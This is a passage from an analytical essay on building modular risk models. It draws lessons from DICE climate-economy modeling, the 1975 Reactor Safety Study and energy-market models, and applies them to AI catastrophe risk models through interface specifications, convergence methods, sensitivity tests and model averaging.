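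DICE-2016 had two errors that roughly canceled in its headline carbon price, so checking that price alone would not have revealed them. The errors stopped canceling when the policy changed. Without a climate policy, DICE-2016 gives temperatures within the range of climate scientists' models. Under the carbon tax it calculates as optimal, it gives higher temperatures than a version fitted to a climate model with especially strong warming. The mismatch therefore did the most harm in comparisons between policies, which are the main purpose of such a model.

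Uncertainty in climate science affected the price more than the mismatch did. In a simple version of the economy where damage rises with the square of warming, fitting the climate modules to different plausible climate models changed the price by a factor of four.

### Growth fixed before the damage is known

The scientists' models also have an interface problem, because they run on scenarios written in advance. Each scenario starts with assumptions about population, economic growth and energy, which are used to project emissions. The climate model calculates the warming from those emissions, and economists then estimate how much the warming will damage the economy. But the scenario assumed growth without that damage. If the damage is large, the scenario should have had a smaller economy and lower emissions.

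DICE avoids part of this problem by solving its modules together, so that damage lowers output and emissions. But it takes productivity growth as given, much as GATE takes the general level of technology as given. *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021) objects that economists assume people will be about ten times as productive as they are today, and that DICE can't produce an economic collapse at any level of damage. If an economy grows tenfold regardless of warming, losing half of its output to warming would still leave it five times as large as today.

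Estimated losses depend heavily on whether damage reduces the level of output or its growth rate. An economy that grows by 2% a year is 4.9 times as large after 80 years. If warming reduces output by 10% in the final year, the economy is 4.4 times as large. If warming instead reduces growth to 1.5% a year, the economy is 3.3 times as large, about a third smaller than it would have been without warming.

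In *Economic carbon cycle feedbacks may offset additional warming from natural feedbacks*, Woodard, Davis and Randerson (2019) modeled a high-emissions scenario in which climate damage reduces economic activity. This reduced fossil fuel emissions by 13% over the century and lowered the carbon dioxide concentration in 2100 by more than 100 parts per million. Weakening natural carbon sinks raised the concentration by about the same amount, so a model with only this natural feedback would have overestimated it.

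Moore and Diaz (2015), in *Temperature impacts on economic growth warrant stringent mitigation policy*, changed DICE so that warming slowed economic growth itself. This made the estimated cost of emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide several times larger. Including the feedback from warming to the economy can thus lower the forecast of warming, because a poorer world emits less, and raise the value of preventing it, because slower growth compounds. Both effects are too large to ignore, but the two results come from different models, so they should not simply be added together.

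### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

In a nuclear risk study, the joined parts are mostly pumps, valves and operators. The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, estimated how likely a reactor core was to melt. Commercial light-water reactors had run for a combined several hundred years without a core melt, so the study team calculated the probability from chains of smaller failures. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that an official named Hanauer was persuaded but uneasy, asking, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

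The team estimated the probability at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an uncertainty range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000. After heavy criticism of the study, the NRC appointed a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called fault trees and event trees sound, but concluded that the study had "greatly understated" its uncertainty. They couldn't say whether the estimated probability was too high or too low.

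Their most striking example concerns control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction when operators or automatic systems insert them. The team wanted the chance that three adjacent rods would all fail, and its figure for one rod was 1 in 10,000, or 10^−4. If rods fail independently, the chance for all three is

(10^−4)³ = 10^−12

But a single cause might disable them all. If that happens in 1% of the cases where one rod fails, the chance is

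0.01 × 10^−4 = 10^−6

These answers differ by a factor of a million. The team treated them as lower and upper bounds and took the square root of their product, which gave 10^−9. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind." The lower bound was absurdly low, and nothing justified placing the truth midway between the bounds on a logarithmic scale. An ordinary average would have been 500 times as high, at 5 × 10^−7.

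The reviewers preferred an estimate based on experience. Operators of a US-designed reactor in Germany had found its emergency shutdown system inoperable during a test. One such failure in 659 reactor-years is about 0.0015 per year. With monthly tests, a failure would go unnoticed for about two weeks on average, so the chance of finding the system broken when it was needed was

0.0015 × 2/52 = 0.00006

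or about 1 in 17,000. That was four to five times the study's estimate for the shutdown system as a whole. The gap is much smaller than the factor of 500, although a single failure is thin evidence too.

Uncertainty also got lost between stages of the calculation. The square root hid the enormous range for the control rods, and the team failed to carry some errors in its estimates of containment failure and health effects through to the final results. It examined only two reactors in detail, then extended the results to 98 others without estimating the extra uncertainty. In the calculation, an automatic pump shutoff at one of the two made one kind of core melt ten times less likely, but many other reactors lacked that shutoff in 1975.

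There was also a mismatch between the study and its readers, some of whom took the team's reported medians for averages. The average is higher than the median in the skewed distributions that the team used. If the range of a factor of five either way has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the average is 1.6 times the median. If the range should be a factor of 30, the average is 8.5 times the median. A range that is too narrow can therefore make the expected risk too low even when the median is right.

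Other reviewers also thought the range was too narrow. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which drew on reviews by the electricity industry's research institute, concluded that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13. But it also estimated that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high. Lewis said in an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that he thought Norman Rasmussen, who had led the study, agreed about the uncertainty.

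### How practice changed after Three Mile Island

The Lewis review made the NRC's staff wary of probabilistic methods. One official recalled a "chilling effect", according to the NRC's short history *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011). In 1979 an accident destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. It began with a small loss of cooling water, and operator error made it worse. The 1975 study had identified both as important contributors to the risk of a core melt.

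Lewis and colleagues had complained a year earlier that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect those findings. They had advised using the study to decide which dangers deserved attention, and avoiding absolute probabilities where data was poor. One accident can't establish that the study ranked the dangers correctly, but it supports that advice, because the ranking was useful even though its estimate of total risk couldn't be trusted.

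Regulators slowly returned to using risk assessment. Analysts now commonly account for shared causes with a beta factor, the share of a component's failures that also disable its duplicates, which they estimate from failure records where they can. With the 1% from the control rod example as the beta factor, the chance of losing all three rods is about 1 in a million. Adding a fourth rod barely reduces that chance, because the shared cause would disable it too. If the rods failed independently, a fourth would make losing them all 10,000 times less likely.

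The NRC's 1990 study of five plants, *Severe Accident Risks*, used expert panels to estimate many of the most uncertain parameters and carried the uncertainty through the calculation by random sampling. Plant studies also came to have a more routine use. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* explains that they can show the seriousness of an actual event, such as the discovery that an emergency pump doesn't work.

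### Modules tuned together

Folini and colleagues could tell which of DICE's modules was responsible for which error. The philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg doubt that anyone can do this for the largest climate models. Their argument, in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism* (2010), runs roughly as follows:

1. The modules exchange results throughout a run, so the performance of each depends on the others. An ocean module, for example, needs winds from the atmosphere module and returns heat to it.
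2. Modelers adjust the modules until the whole model fits observations, sometimes with patches that have no other justification. One module may therefore compensate for another's error.
3. Programmers write new modules to work with the old ones, so early choices become hard to undo.
4. When the whole model does well or badly, it is therefore extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to say which modules deserve the credit or blame.
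5. Teams that began with different choices will probably go on producing different forecasts.

The second premise causes so much trouble because correcting one module can make the whole model less accurate. Suppose a model multiplies the results of two modules, whose correct values are 3 and 4. The modelers can observe only the product, 12, and have tuned the modules to 2 and 6. If someone then corrects the first module from 2 to 3, the product rises to 18, and the team may well reject the correction because the model no longer matches the observed value.

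DICE-2016 also had compensating errors, but its case weakens the fourth step. Folini and colleagues could separate the errors because each module had its own test. If modelers can observe the 3 and the 4 as well as the 12, tuning can't hide much. However, the test results for DICE came from the large climate models, which are the subject of Lenhard and Winsberg's argument.

O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, replies that scientists do succeed in diagnosing errors in large models, perhaps because they know from working with the models how they behave, even if they can't fully put that knowledge into words. He suggests that scientists say in advance which errors they expect and compile an "error repertoire" for later use.

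Some recent climate models gave values for climate sensitivity, the long-term warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, outside the range scientists expected from earlier models. *Fixing High-ECS Models* uses these models to reconsider the argument and notes that finding the reason for the unusual values is difficult. The hard part is finding which module to change without upsetting others that were tuned to work with it. O'Loughlin's evidence suggests that "impossible" is too strong a description, but if the task is still "extremely difficult", that is a problem for anyone who wants to take one module out of a tuned model and use it elsewhere.

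The ecological modelers Alexey Voinov and Herman Shugart (2013) warned about that kind of reuse in *'Integronsters', integral and integrated modeling*. An integronster is a set of joined models that works well as software but is ugly or useless as a model. Programmers treat the component models as finished, but the scientists who built them keep revising and recalibrating them. Each revision can affect every module further down the chain, which removes much of the benefit of developing modules separately.

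Their remedy is to put measured data between the modules and pass on only the change a module predicts. Suppose a river module calculates that 120 tonnes of nitrogen reach a bay each year, while the measured amount is 100. The bay module's builders tuned it to the measurements. A new farming policy reduces the river module's figure by 10%, to 108. If the bay module receives 108, it will show more pollution than today, even though the policy reduces pollution. If the modellers instead apply the 10% reduction to the measured 100, the bay module will receive the correct figure of 90.

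This works only where somebody has measured the quantity passed between the modules, and it assumes that the river module predicts changes better than levels.

### What carries over to AI models

The warnings about shared causes and narrow ranges also apply to AI risk models. Jackson and colleagues take inspiration from the Reactor Safety Study, but the models they describe mostly still treat parameters as independent. This is harder for AI modelers to correct than it was for the 1975 team. Nuclear analysts can estimate a beta factor by counting failures of identical pumps, but there is no record of how often a fast takeoff causes both safety research and regulation to fail.

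The problem of fixed growth could be worse for AI. In the example above, climate damage changes growth by a fraction of a percentage point, whereas in GATE, AI raises it by many percentage points. A long forecast that fixes growth in one module but lets AI raise it in another could have a far larger error than any climate scenario.

The DICE comparison also depended on a more detailed model that specialists trust, which AI modelers mostly lack. AI modelers can check a module on chip prices or software efficiency against measured trends. But they have no equivalent of the scientists' climate models for the speed of takeoff or the chance that rival companies deploy an unsafe system, so two AI models may disagree on these without anyone knowing which to recalibrate.

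The 1975 study's success in identifying dangers is only partly encouraging. Engineers had designed the reactor and could list most of its parts, yet the Lewis group was divided over whether the study team might have missed an important sequence of failures. Jackson and colleagues point out that classical risk assessment assumes analysts can specify in advance how a system can fail. General-purpose AI systems work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. A ranking of AI dangers could therefore be correct about every danger it includes and still omit the worst one.

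Lenhard and Winsberg's argument applies less to most AI models, because there are few outcomes to tune them against. Most of GATE's parameters come from separate sources, so errors in one module have had little chance to offset errors in another. The AI Futures Project came closer to tuning when it kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate of faster AI progress. Some of those simulations might match because they overestimate how much AI helps with research and underestimate how quickly improvements get harder to find. The two errors could cancel in 2026 but stop cancelling later, as DICE's did under a carbon tax.

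Modelers can also tune a model without data, by adjusting it until its results look reasonable to them. GATE's builders tried to avoid this. Tuning to expectations can hide errors as effectively as tuning to observations, and it doesn't guarantee that the model fits the past.

With little tuning, it should be easier to see what each module contributes to an AI risk model's result, but there is also less evidence that any of the modules is right. Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can validate a model of catastrophic risk without outcomes to compare it with, and the model is meant to help prevent those outcomes. Nuclear analysts were able to learn from Three Mile Island, a severe accident that was far less deadly than the worst cases they had studied. AI risk modelers could similarly learn from near misses, but Jackson and colleagues find that these are not well documented.

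## Methods for aligning, testing and comparing modules

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) has used a modular model to project the country's energy markets since its 1994 annual outlook. Separate modules cover coal, electricity, transport and so on, and a data dictionary defines every variable they share. According to EIA's *Integrating Module of the National Energy Modeling System* (2025), the main energy quantities are in trillions of British thermal units and the prices are in 1987 dollars per million units, for each year from 1990 to 2050. Someone who rewrites the coal module can therefore look up which year's dollars the electricity module uses.

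A written specification of this kind is the cheapest remedy for mismatches in AI models. Each interface variable needs four entries, shown here for the ransom payments that most of the simulated experts got wrong:

| Entry | Ransom payment |
|---|---|
| Definition | Money a small company pays its attackers after one ransomware attack |
| Unit | US dollars at 2025 prices |
| Date | Attacks during 2026 |
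| Condition | The company has decided to pay |

The last row would probably have prevented the mistake. A specification also helps when specialists use one word for different quantities. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines "uplift" as a change in human performance due to AI, and notes that safety researchers, unlike others, use the word with a focus on risk. In SaferAI's models, uplift is the added harm, in dollars. If a trial found that AI raises people's success rate by 40%, a careless modeler could enter this as a 40% rise in harm.

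If two definitions don't match, someone has to build a small model that translates one quantity into the other. Writing the specifications takes a few hours per variable, most of it spent debating what they should say. The specifications fail when an assumption seems so obvious that nobody writes it down.

### One owner for each shared variable

*A decision support system for addressing food security in the UK* (Barons, Fonseca and colleagues, 2020) deals with a similar problem among panels of experts on different parts of the food system. Flooding can disrupt both growing food and delivering it. If the farming and transport panels each make their own flood forecast, the combined model contains two different forecasts of the same flooding. The solution is to move flood risk out of both modules to a separate panel and have the other panels use its distribution. In an AI model, takeoff speed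 and the pace of adoption could likewise each be assigned to a single panel.

The panels also agree on a common structure and on a narrative of what might happen in each part of the system. If they strongly disagree about whether one variable affects another, Barons and colleagues usually include the link at first and later test whether it matters.

A shared narrative for AI experts could be half a page long, stating how quickly companies adopt AI, how many developers lead the field, and whether there is a war over Taiwan. Using a single scenario makes the experts' answers consistent, but the answers then apply only to that scenario. In the three-module example, a fast takeoff gives a risk of 0.72 and a slow one 0.12, so the modeler needs answers for both. Each extra scenario adds a full set of questions. SaferAI's experts gave 200 numbers each, so four scenarios would have required 800 from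 each expert.

Experts must also accept each panel's judgment on the subject assigned to it. *Coherent combination of probabilistic outputs for group decision making* (Leonelli, Riccomagno and Smith, 2017) lists this among the conditions for a joined model to be justifiable, along with agreement on the variables, the policies to compare and the form of the goals. County officials planning school meals can probably meet these conditions, but AI safety researchers, who disagreed about what a mesa-optimizer is, would find it much harder.

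### Passing on more than an average

After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, European institutes built a joint system to advise governments during nuclear emergencies. One module estimated how much radioactive material would escape, and others estimated how it would spread and whom it would harm. Smith, Barons and Leonelli (2015) write in *Coherent Frameworks for Statistical Inference serving Integrating Decision Support Systems* that the modules ended up passing on only averages, which the three researchers consider very misleading.

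Suppose, with invented numbers, that a town has a 90% chance of receiving 10 units of radiation and a 10% chance of receiving 200. The average is 29. If the next module recommends evacuation above 100 units, it will see no reason for concern, although there is a one in ten chance of twice the limit. If harm instead rises with the square of the dose, the average gives 29² = 841, while the correct expected value is

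0.9 × 10² + 0.1 × 200² = 4,090

or nearly five times as much.

The receiving module doesn't always need the full distribution. Leonelli and colleagues work out which summaries are enough for a given goal. The average and variance are enough to calculate the expected squared dose, which is the square of the average (841) plus the variance (3,249), or 4,090. They aren't enough for the evacuation rule, which requires the probability that the dose exceeds 100.

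When two quantities share a cause, the modules have to pass them on together. In the three-module example, the strategic module needs this table:

| | Alignment unsolved | Alignment solved |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Slow takeoff | 0.21 | 0.49 |

From this table, the module calculates 0.24 × 0.9 + 0.21 × 0.4 = 0.30, the correct answer. The table doubles in size with every extra yes-or-no variable, so in practice it is easier to pass the simulated runs themselves between modules. If run 17 has a fast takeoff in one module, it has a fast takeoff in all of them. This keeps the modules consistent, but it can't add a dependence between variables that nobody built into the runs.

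### Running modules until they agree

For each year of its projection, EIA handles feedback by repeating the calculation until the modules agree, as in the looped takeoff example. The demand modules calculate quantities from energy prices, the supply modules calculate prices from quantities, and the program compares each value with the one from the previous round. It typically accepts a difference of about 1% for regional values, then runs one more round to check that the solution is stable.

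The process can also run away. Suppose AI companies want 100 million chips minus 15 million for every $1,000 in the price, and the price is $2,000 plus $100 for every million chips sold. The two modules agree at 28 million chips and $4,800. But a modeler who starts at 30 million gets a price of $5,000, which cuts demand to 25 million, which lowers the price to $4,500, and so on. The values swing further from the answer each time. EIA's remedy, called relaxation, is to move only part of the way toward each new value. Here the modeler moves half the way:

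| Round | Chips, full steps (millions) | Chips, half steps (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 25 | 27.5 |
| 2 | 32.5 | 28.1 |
| 3 | 21.3 | 28.0 |
| 4 | 38.1 | 28.0 |

Relaxation doesn't always work, because some of EIA's modules respond in steps, as when a power company switches fuels at a certain price. The values can then keep jumping between two points however much relaxation is used, although the jumps may be small enough to ignore. The program stops after a set number of rounds, lists the variables that did not converge, and moves on to the next year.

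A second, outer loop handles expectations. For example, a company planning a pipeline needs to know future demand. The program takes expected demand from its previous run of all the years, compares it with the demand it now calculates, and repeats, typically for four or more cycles. EIA grades the match from A, for a difference of 0.5% or less, to F, for 15% or more. An AI model could use the same approach, instead of a single planner who chooses everything, to handle GATE's problem that investment depends on the future it creates.

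Agreement between modules shows only that they use the same number. If one module counts chips and the other counts servers with eight chips each, repeated exchanges between them may still converge on the wrong value.

Feedback can also carry an error in one module back into another module's estimate. In the three-module example, news of a bad outcome raises the probability of a fast takeoff from 0.3 to 0.72. But if the safety module's two numbers have been swapped by mistake, the probability should instead fall to 0.27. *Bayesian inference for misspecified generative models* (2023) reviews a remedy called cutting feedback, which stops evidence from passing back through a suspect module into a trusted one. In this example, it would keep the estimate at 0.3, close to the correct 0.27.

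Cutting feedback also discards good evidence. If the safety module's only mistake is using 0.3 instead of 0.4, the correct figure is 0.66, and the full model's 0.72 is much closer to it than the cut model's 0.3. *Bayesian Modular Inference for Copula Models with Potentially Misspecified Marginals* (2026) notes that the full model can be preferable when the fault is moderate, and develops an intermediate method that lets some feedback through. The modeler still has to judge how faulty the suspect module is, which is often unknown.

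### A register that says when to update

Modules that agree at the start won't stay in agreement if the world changes. The workshop report by Jackson and colleagues recommends a register that lists the assumptions behind each parameter, the evidence for them, and how confident the modelers are. Maintainers would watch incident databases, threat intelligence and records of how attackers use AI systems. A much more capable AI system, a new kind of attack or a failed assumption would trigger an update. Most workshop participants preferred such triggers to a fixed schedule alone, which could delay needed updates or require unnecessary ones.

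For a modular model, each entry in the register of assumptions should also list the modules that use the assumption. If two modules rely on the same estimate of chip prices and the modelers update only one, the modules will no longer match. The register is easy to start, but acting on it requires people with time, authority and access to information. Participants already considered AI risk modeling under-resourced.

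### Testing a model before the outcome

Even without a record of catastrophes, modelers can test parts of a model. Sensitivity analysis is the easiest test. The modeler changes one input, leaves the rest alone, and looks at the result. Here is the effect of adding 0.1 to each probability in the three-module example, first with the original 0.3 chance of a fast takeoff and then with 0.5:

| Probability raised by 0.1 | Added risk, starting from 0.3 | Added risk, starting from 0.5 |
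|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 6.0 points | 6.0 points |
| Alignment unsolved after a fast takeoff | 2.7 points | 4.5 points |
| Alignment unsolved after a slow takeoff | 2.8 points | 2.0 points |
| Deployment after a fast takeoff | 2.4 points | 4.0 points |
| Deployment after a slow takeoff | 2.1 points | 1.5 points |

Takeoff speed ranks first in both columns, but the order of the other four inputs changes. A funder could reasonably conclude from this model that takeoff speed deserves the most study, but couldn't tell which input deserves the second most.

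Jackson and colleagues suggest checking the stability of such rankings with Shapley values, which average each input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could change. Suppose AI doubles the number of attacks from 100 to 200 and raises their success rate from 5% to 20%, so successful attacks rise from 5 to 40. The increase in the number of attacks adds 5 successful attacks if it happens first and 20 if it happens second. Its Shapley value is the average, 12.5, and the success rate accounts for the remaining 22.5 of the increase. If the ranking stays the same when the modeler uses another group's estimates, the model is at least coherent. But a ranking can also be stable because every version of the model omits the same important variable.

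A trial can test one link directly. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices access to a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The main measure was whether a participant completed three tasks that model the process of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four people with language models succeeded (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%).

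People with language models tended to get further, and more of them than of the people without models reached the step in question for 21 of the 22 steps tracked. An analysis of all the tasks together estimated that people with models were 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Only nine people finished, so the trial could rule out a huge effect on completion but not a doubling.

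In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tasks as those with only the internet. A risk model that used this figure for laboratory work would assume an effect about three times as large as the laboratory trial's estimate. Both measurements may be right, since they concern different tasks, so the specification should identify which one a module needs.

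The laboratory figure is also getting old. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reported from the participants' transcripts that the 2025 models often gave incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. A register that recorded "mid-2025 models" beside the estimate would have marked it for review by now.

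Even with a current trial of wet lab skill uplift, modelers must use judgment to estimate how that uplift affects the likelihood of an outbreak. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold effect in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their estimates of biological risk moved much closer together after they saw the 2025 results and one another's forecasts. The results may have resolved real disagreements, or the forecasters may have influenced one another.

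Jackson and colleagues advise comparing a trial's result with the model's estimate before adding it to the model. Otherwise the modeler loses the chance to find out whether the experts were right. *Forecasting Social Science* analyzes 53,298 forecasts about 100 social science research projects, 66 of which have results. On average, forecasters overestimated the effects, but their average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be larger. If the same holds for AI, experts' estimates of uplift may be more useful for ranking attack steps than for calculating a total in dollars.

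### Predictions that fall due

A model of 2040 can also make predictions for next year. Comparing *AI 2027* with events was a test of this kind. The forecaster first has to connect the early prediction to the final outcome, and *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* describes how. Someone who gives an outcome a 10% chance names an earlier event that would change that estimate. Suppose they think the event has a 20% chance of happening, and that the outcome has a 45% chance if it does and 5% if it doesn't. These answers imply

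0.2 × 0.45 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.13

rather than 0.10. The post treats such inconsistencies as information, since thinking about the event has changed the person's mind. If the event then happens, the forecaster has already committed to 45%, so it can go straight into the register as a trigger.

People can also use these questions to find out where they disagree. They may agree on how likely the event is but not on what it would mean, or each may rely on events the other considers irrelevant. The post suggests that they forecast the questions in each other's question trees instead of having to share one tree.

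For now, a good short-term forecasting record is a weak reason to trust someone's probability of catastrophe. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and domain experts to forecast long-term dangers, including AI. By mid-2025, 38 of their near-term questions had answers, and the Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Institute says it hopes that questions due by 2030 will show whether people who predict well over five to eight years hold different views on long-term existential risk.

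### Several models or one

Jackson and colleagues report on a workshop of 22 experts, where a consensus was emerging that the field will need several risk models, partly because different decisions need different models. Deciding whether an AI system has crossed a threshold requires accuracy near the threshold, while choosing a defense requires an accurate account of cause and effect. Different decisions can also need different evidence. Many current estimates may in effect be lower bounds, because a model covers only some of the ways harm could happen. Lower bounds can help compare defenses but can't show that a system is safe.

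The other reason is that nobody knows which model structure is right. Jackson and colleagues see grounds for more confidence when models with different assumptions give similar answers, and they also count it as a good sign when the models rank interventions in the same order. If the answers differ, the comparison shows which assumptions matter.

A proposed way to combine the models' answers is Bayesian model averaging, which weather forecasters use to give more weight to models that have predicted well. Suppose two models of AI risk start with equal weight, and the risk of catastrophe is 5% in the first and 40% in the second, for an average of 22.5%. Three events then happen, each of which had a 60% chance under the first model and 30% under the second. Each event doubles the odds in favor of the first model, so after all three they are 8 to 1, and the weighted average falls to 8.9%.

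This works for weather because forecasting tomorrow's rain takes the same skill as forecasting next week's. If the three events were all about chip prices, they would be weak evidence of which model predicts governments well, yet the combined risk has fallen by more than half. Modelers could instead keep a separate score for each module. Modules about deployment and loss of control would have hardly any scored predictions, so for those I think reporting a range from 5% to 40% would be more honest than reporting any average.

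Averaging also helps less when models share sources, as MTAIR, GATE and Davidson's model share Ajeya Cotra's report. Suppose five models forecast a date, each with a typical error of ten years. If the errors are independent, the average has a typical error of 4.5 years. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.8, the figure is

10 × √((1 + 4 × 0.8) / 5) = 9.2 years

so the four extra models have contributed almost nothing. The same applies to rankings, since five models that all leave out theft will all rank security too low. Before counting models, somebody should list the sources of each one, change a shared number in all of them at once, and see how far the answers move together.

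The workshop's participants saw some appeal in giving this work to a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which brings together the results of independently built models. They also noted that the IPCC works by consensus, which exposes it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates, and that its reports have understated the pace of climate change relative to the upper range of the models. AI companies and the governments that support them would have similar reasons to prefer low estimates. A smaller group of specialists could work faster, but might struggle to win trust or get information from the companies.

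Jackson and colleagues also recommend independent evaluators, legal protection for people who disclose risks in good faith, and tiered disclosure, in which only trusted bodies see the most sensitive details. Tiered disclosure makes shared sources harder to detect, because if two companies' models use the same confidential estimate, only someone with access to the confidential details of both can tell.

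A major advantage of a single integrated model over a collection is that it exposes contradictions. Suppose one group reports a 72% risk and another 12%. A government couldn't learn from their average, 42%, why they disagree. If both groups had to enter their beliefs in the three-module example, they would find that they disagree only about takeoff speed, and could look for evidence about that.

Smith and colleagues argue that a single probability model of a very large system is usually inappropriate, because no one group could realistically vouch for all of it and it would soon be out of date as specialists revised their parts. They prefer a framework in which each panel of specialists keeps its own model and passes on only the results that the decision requires.

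AI modelers could also compare rival versions of modules within such a framework. EIA's model can already run with some modules switched off, because a file from an earlier run supplies the missing values. Two versions each of the technical, safety and strategic modules would give eight combinations, and comparing their results would show which disagreement changes the answer most. All eight would share the same interfaces and therefore the same omissions, so it would be worth keeping at least one model built differently, such as one based on direct estimates of the total harm by experts who have not seen the framework.
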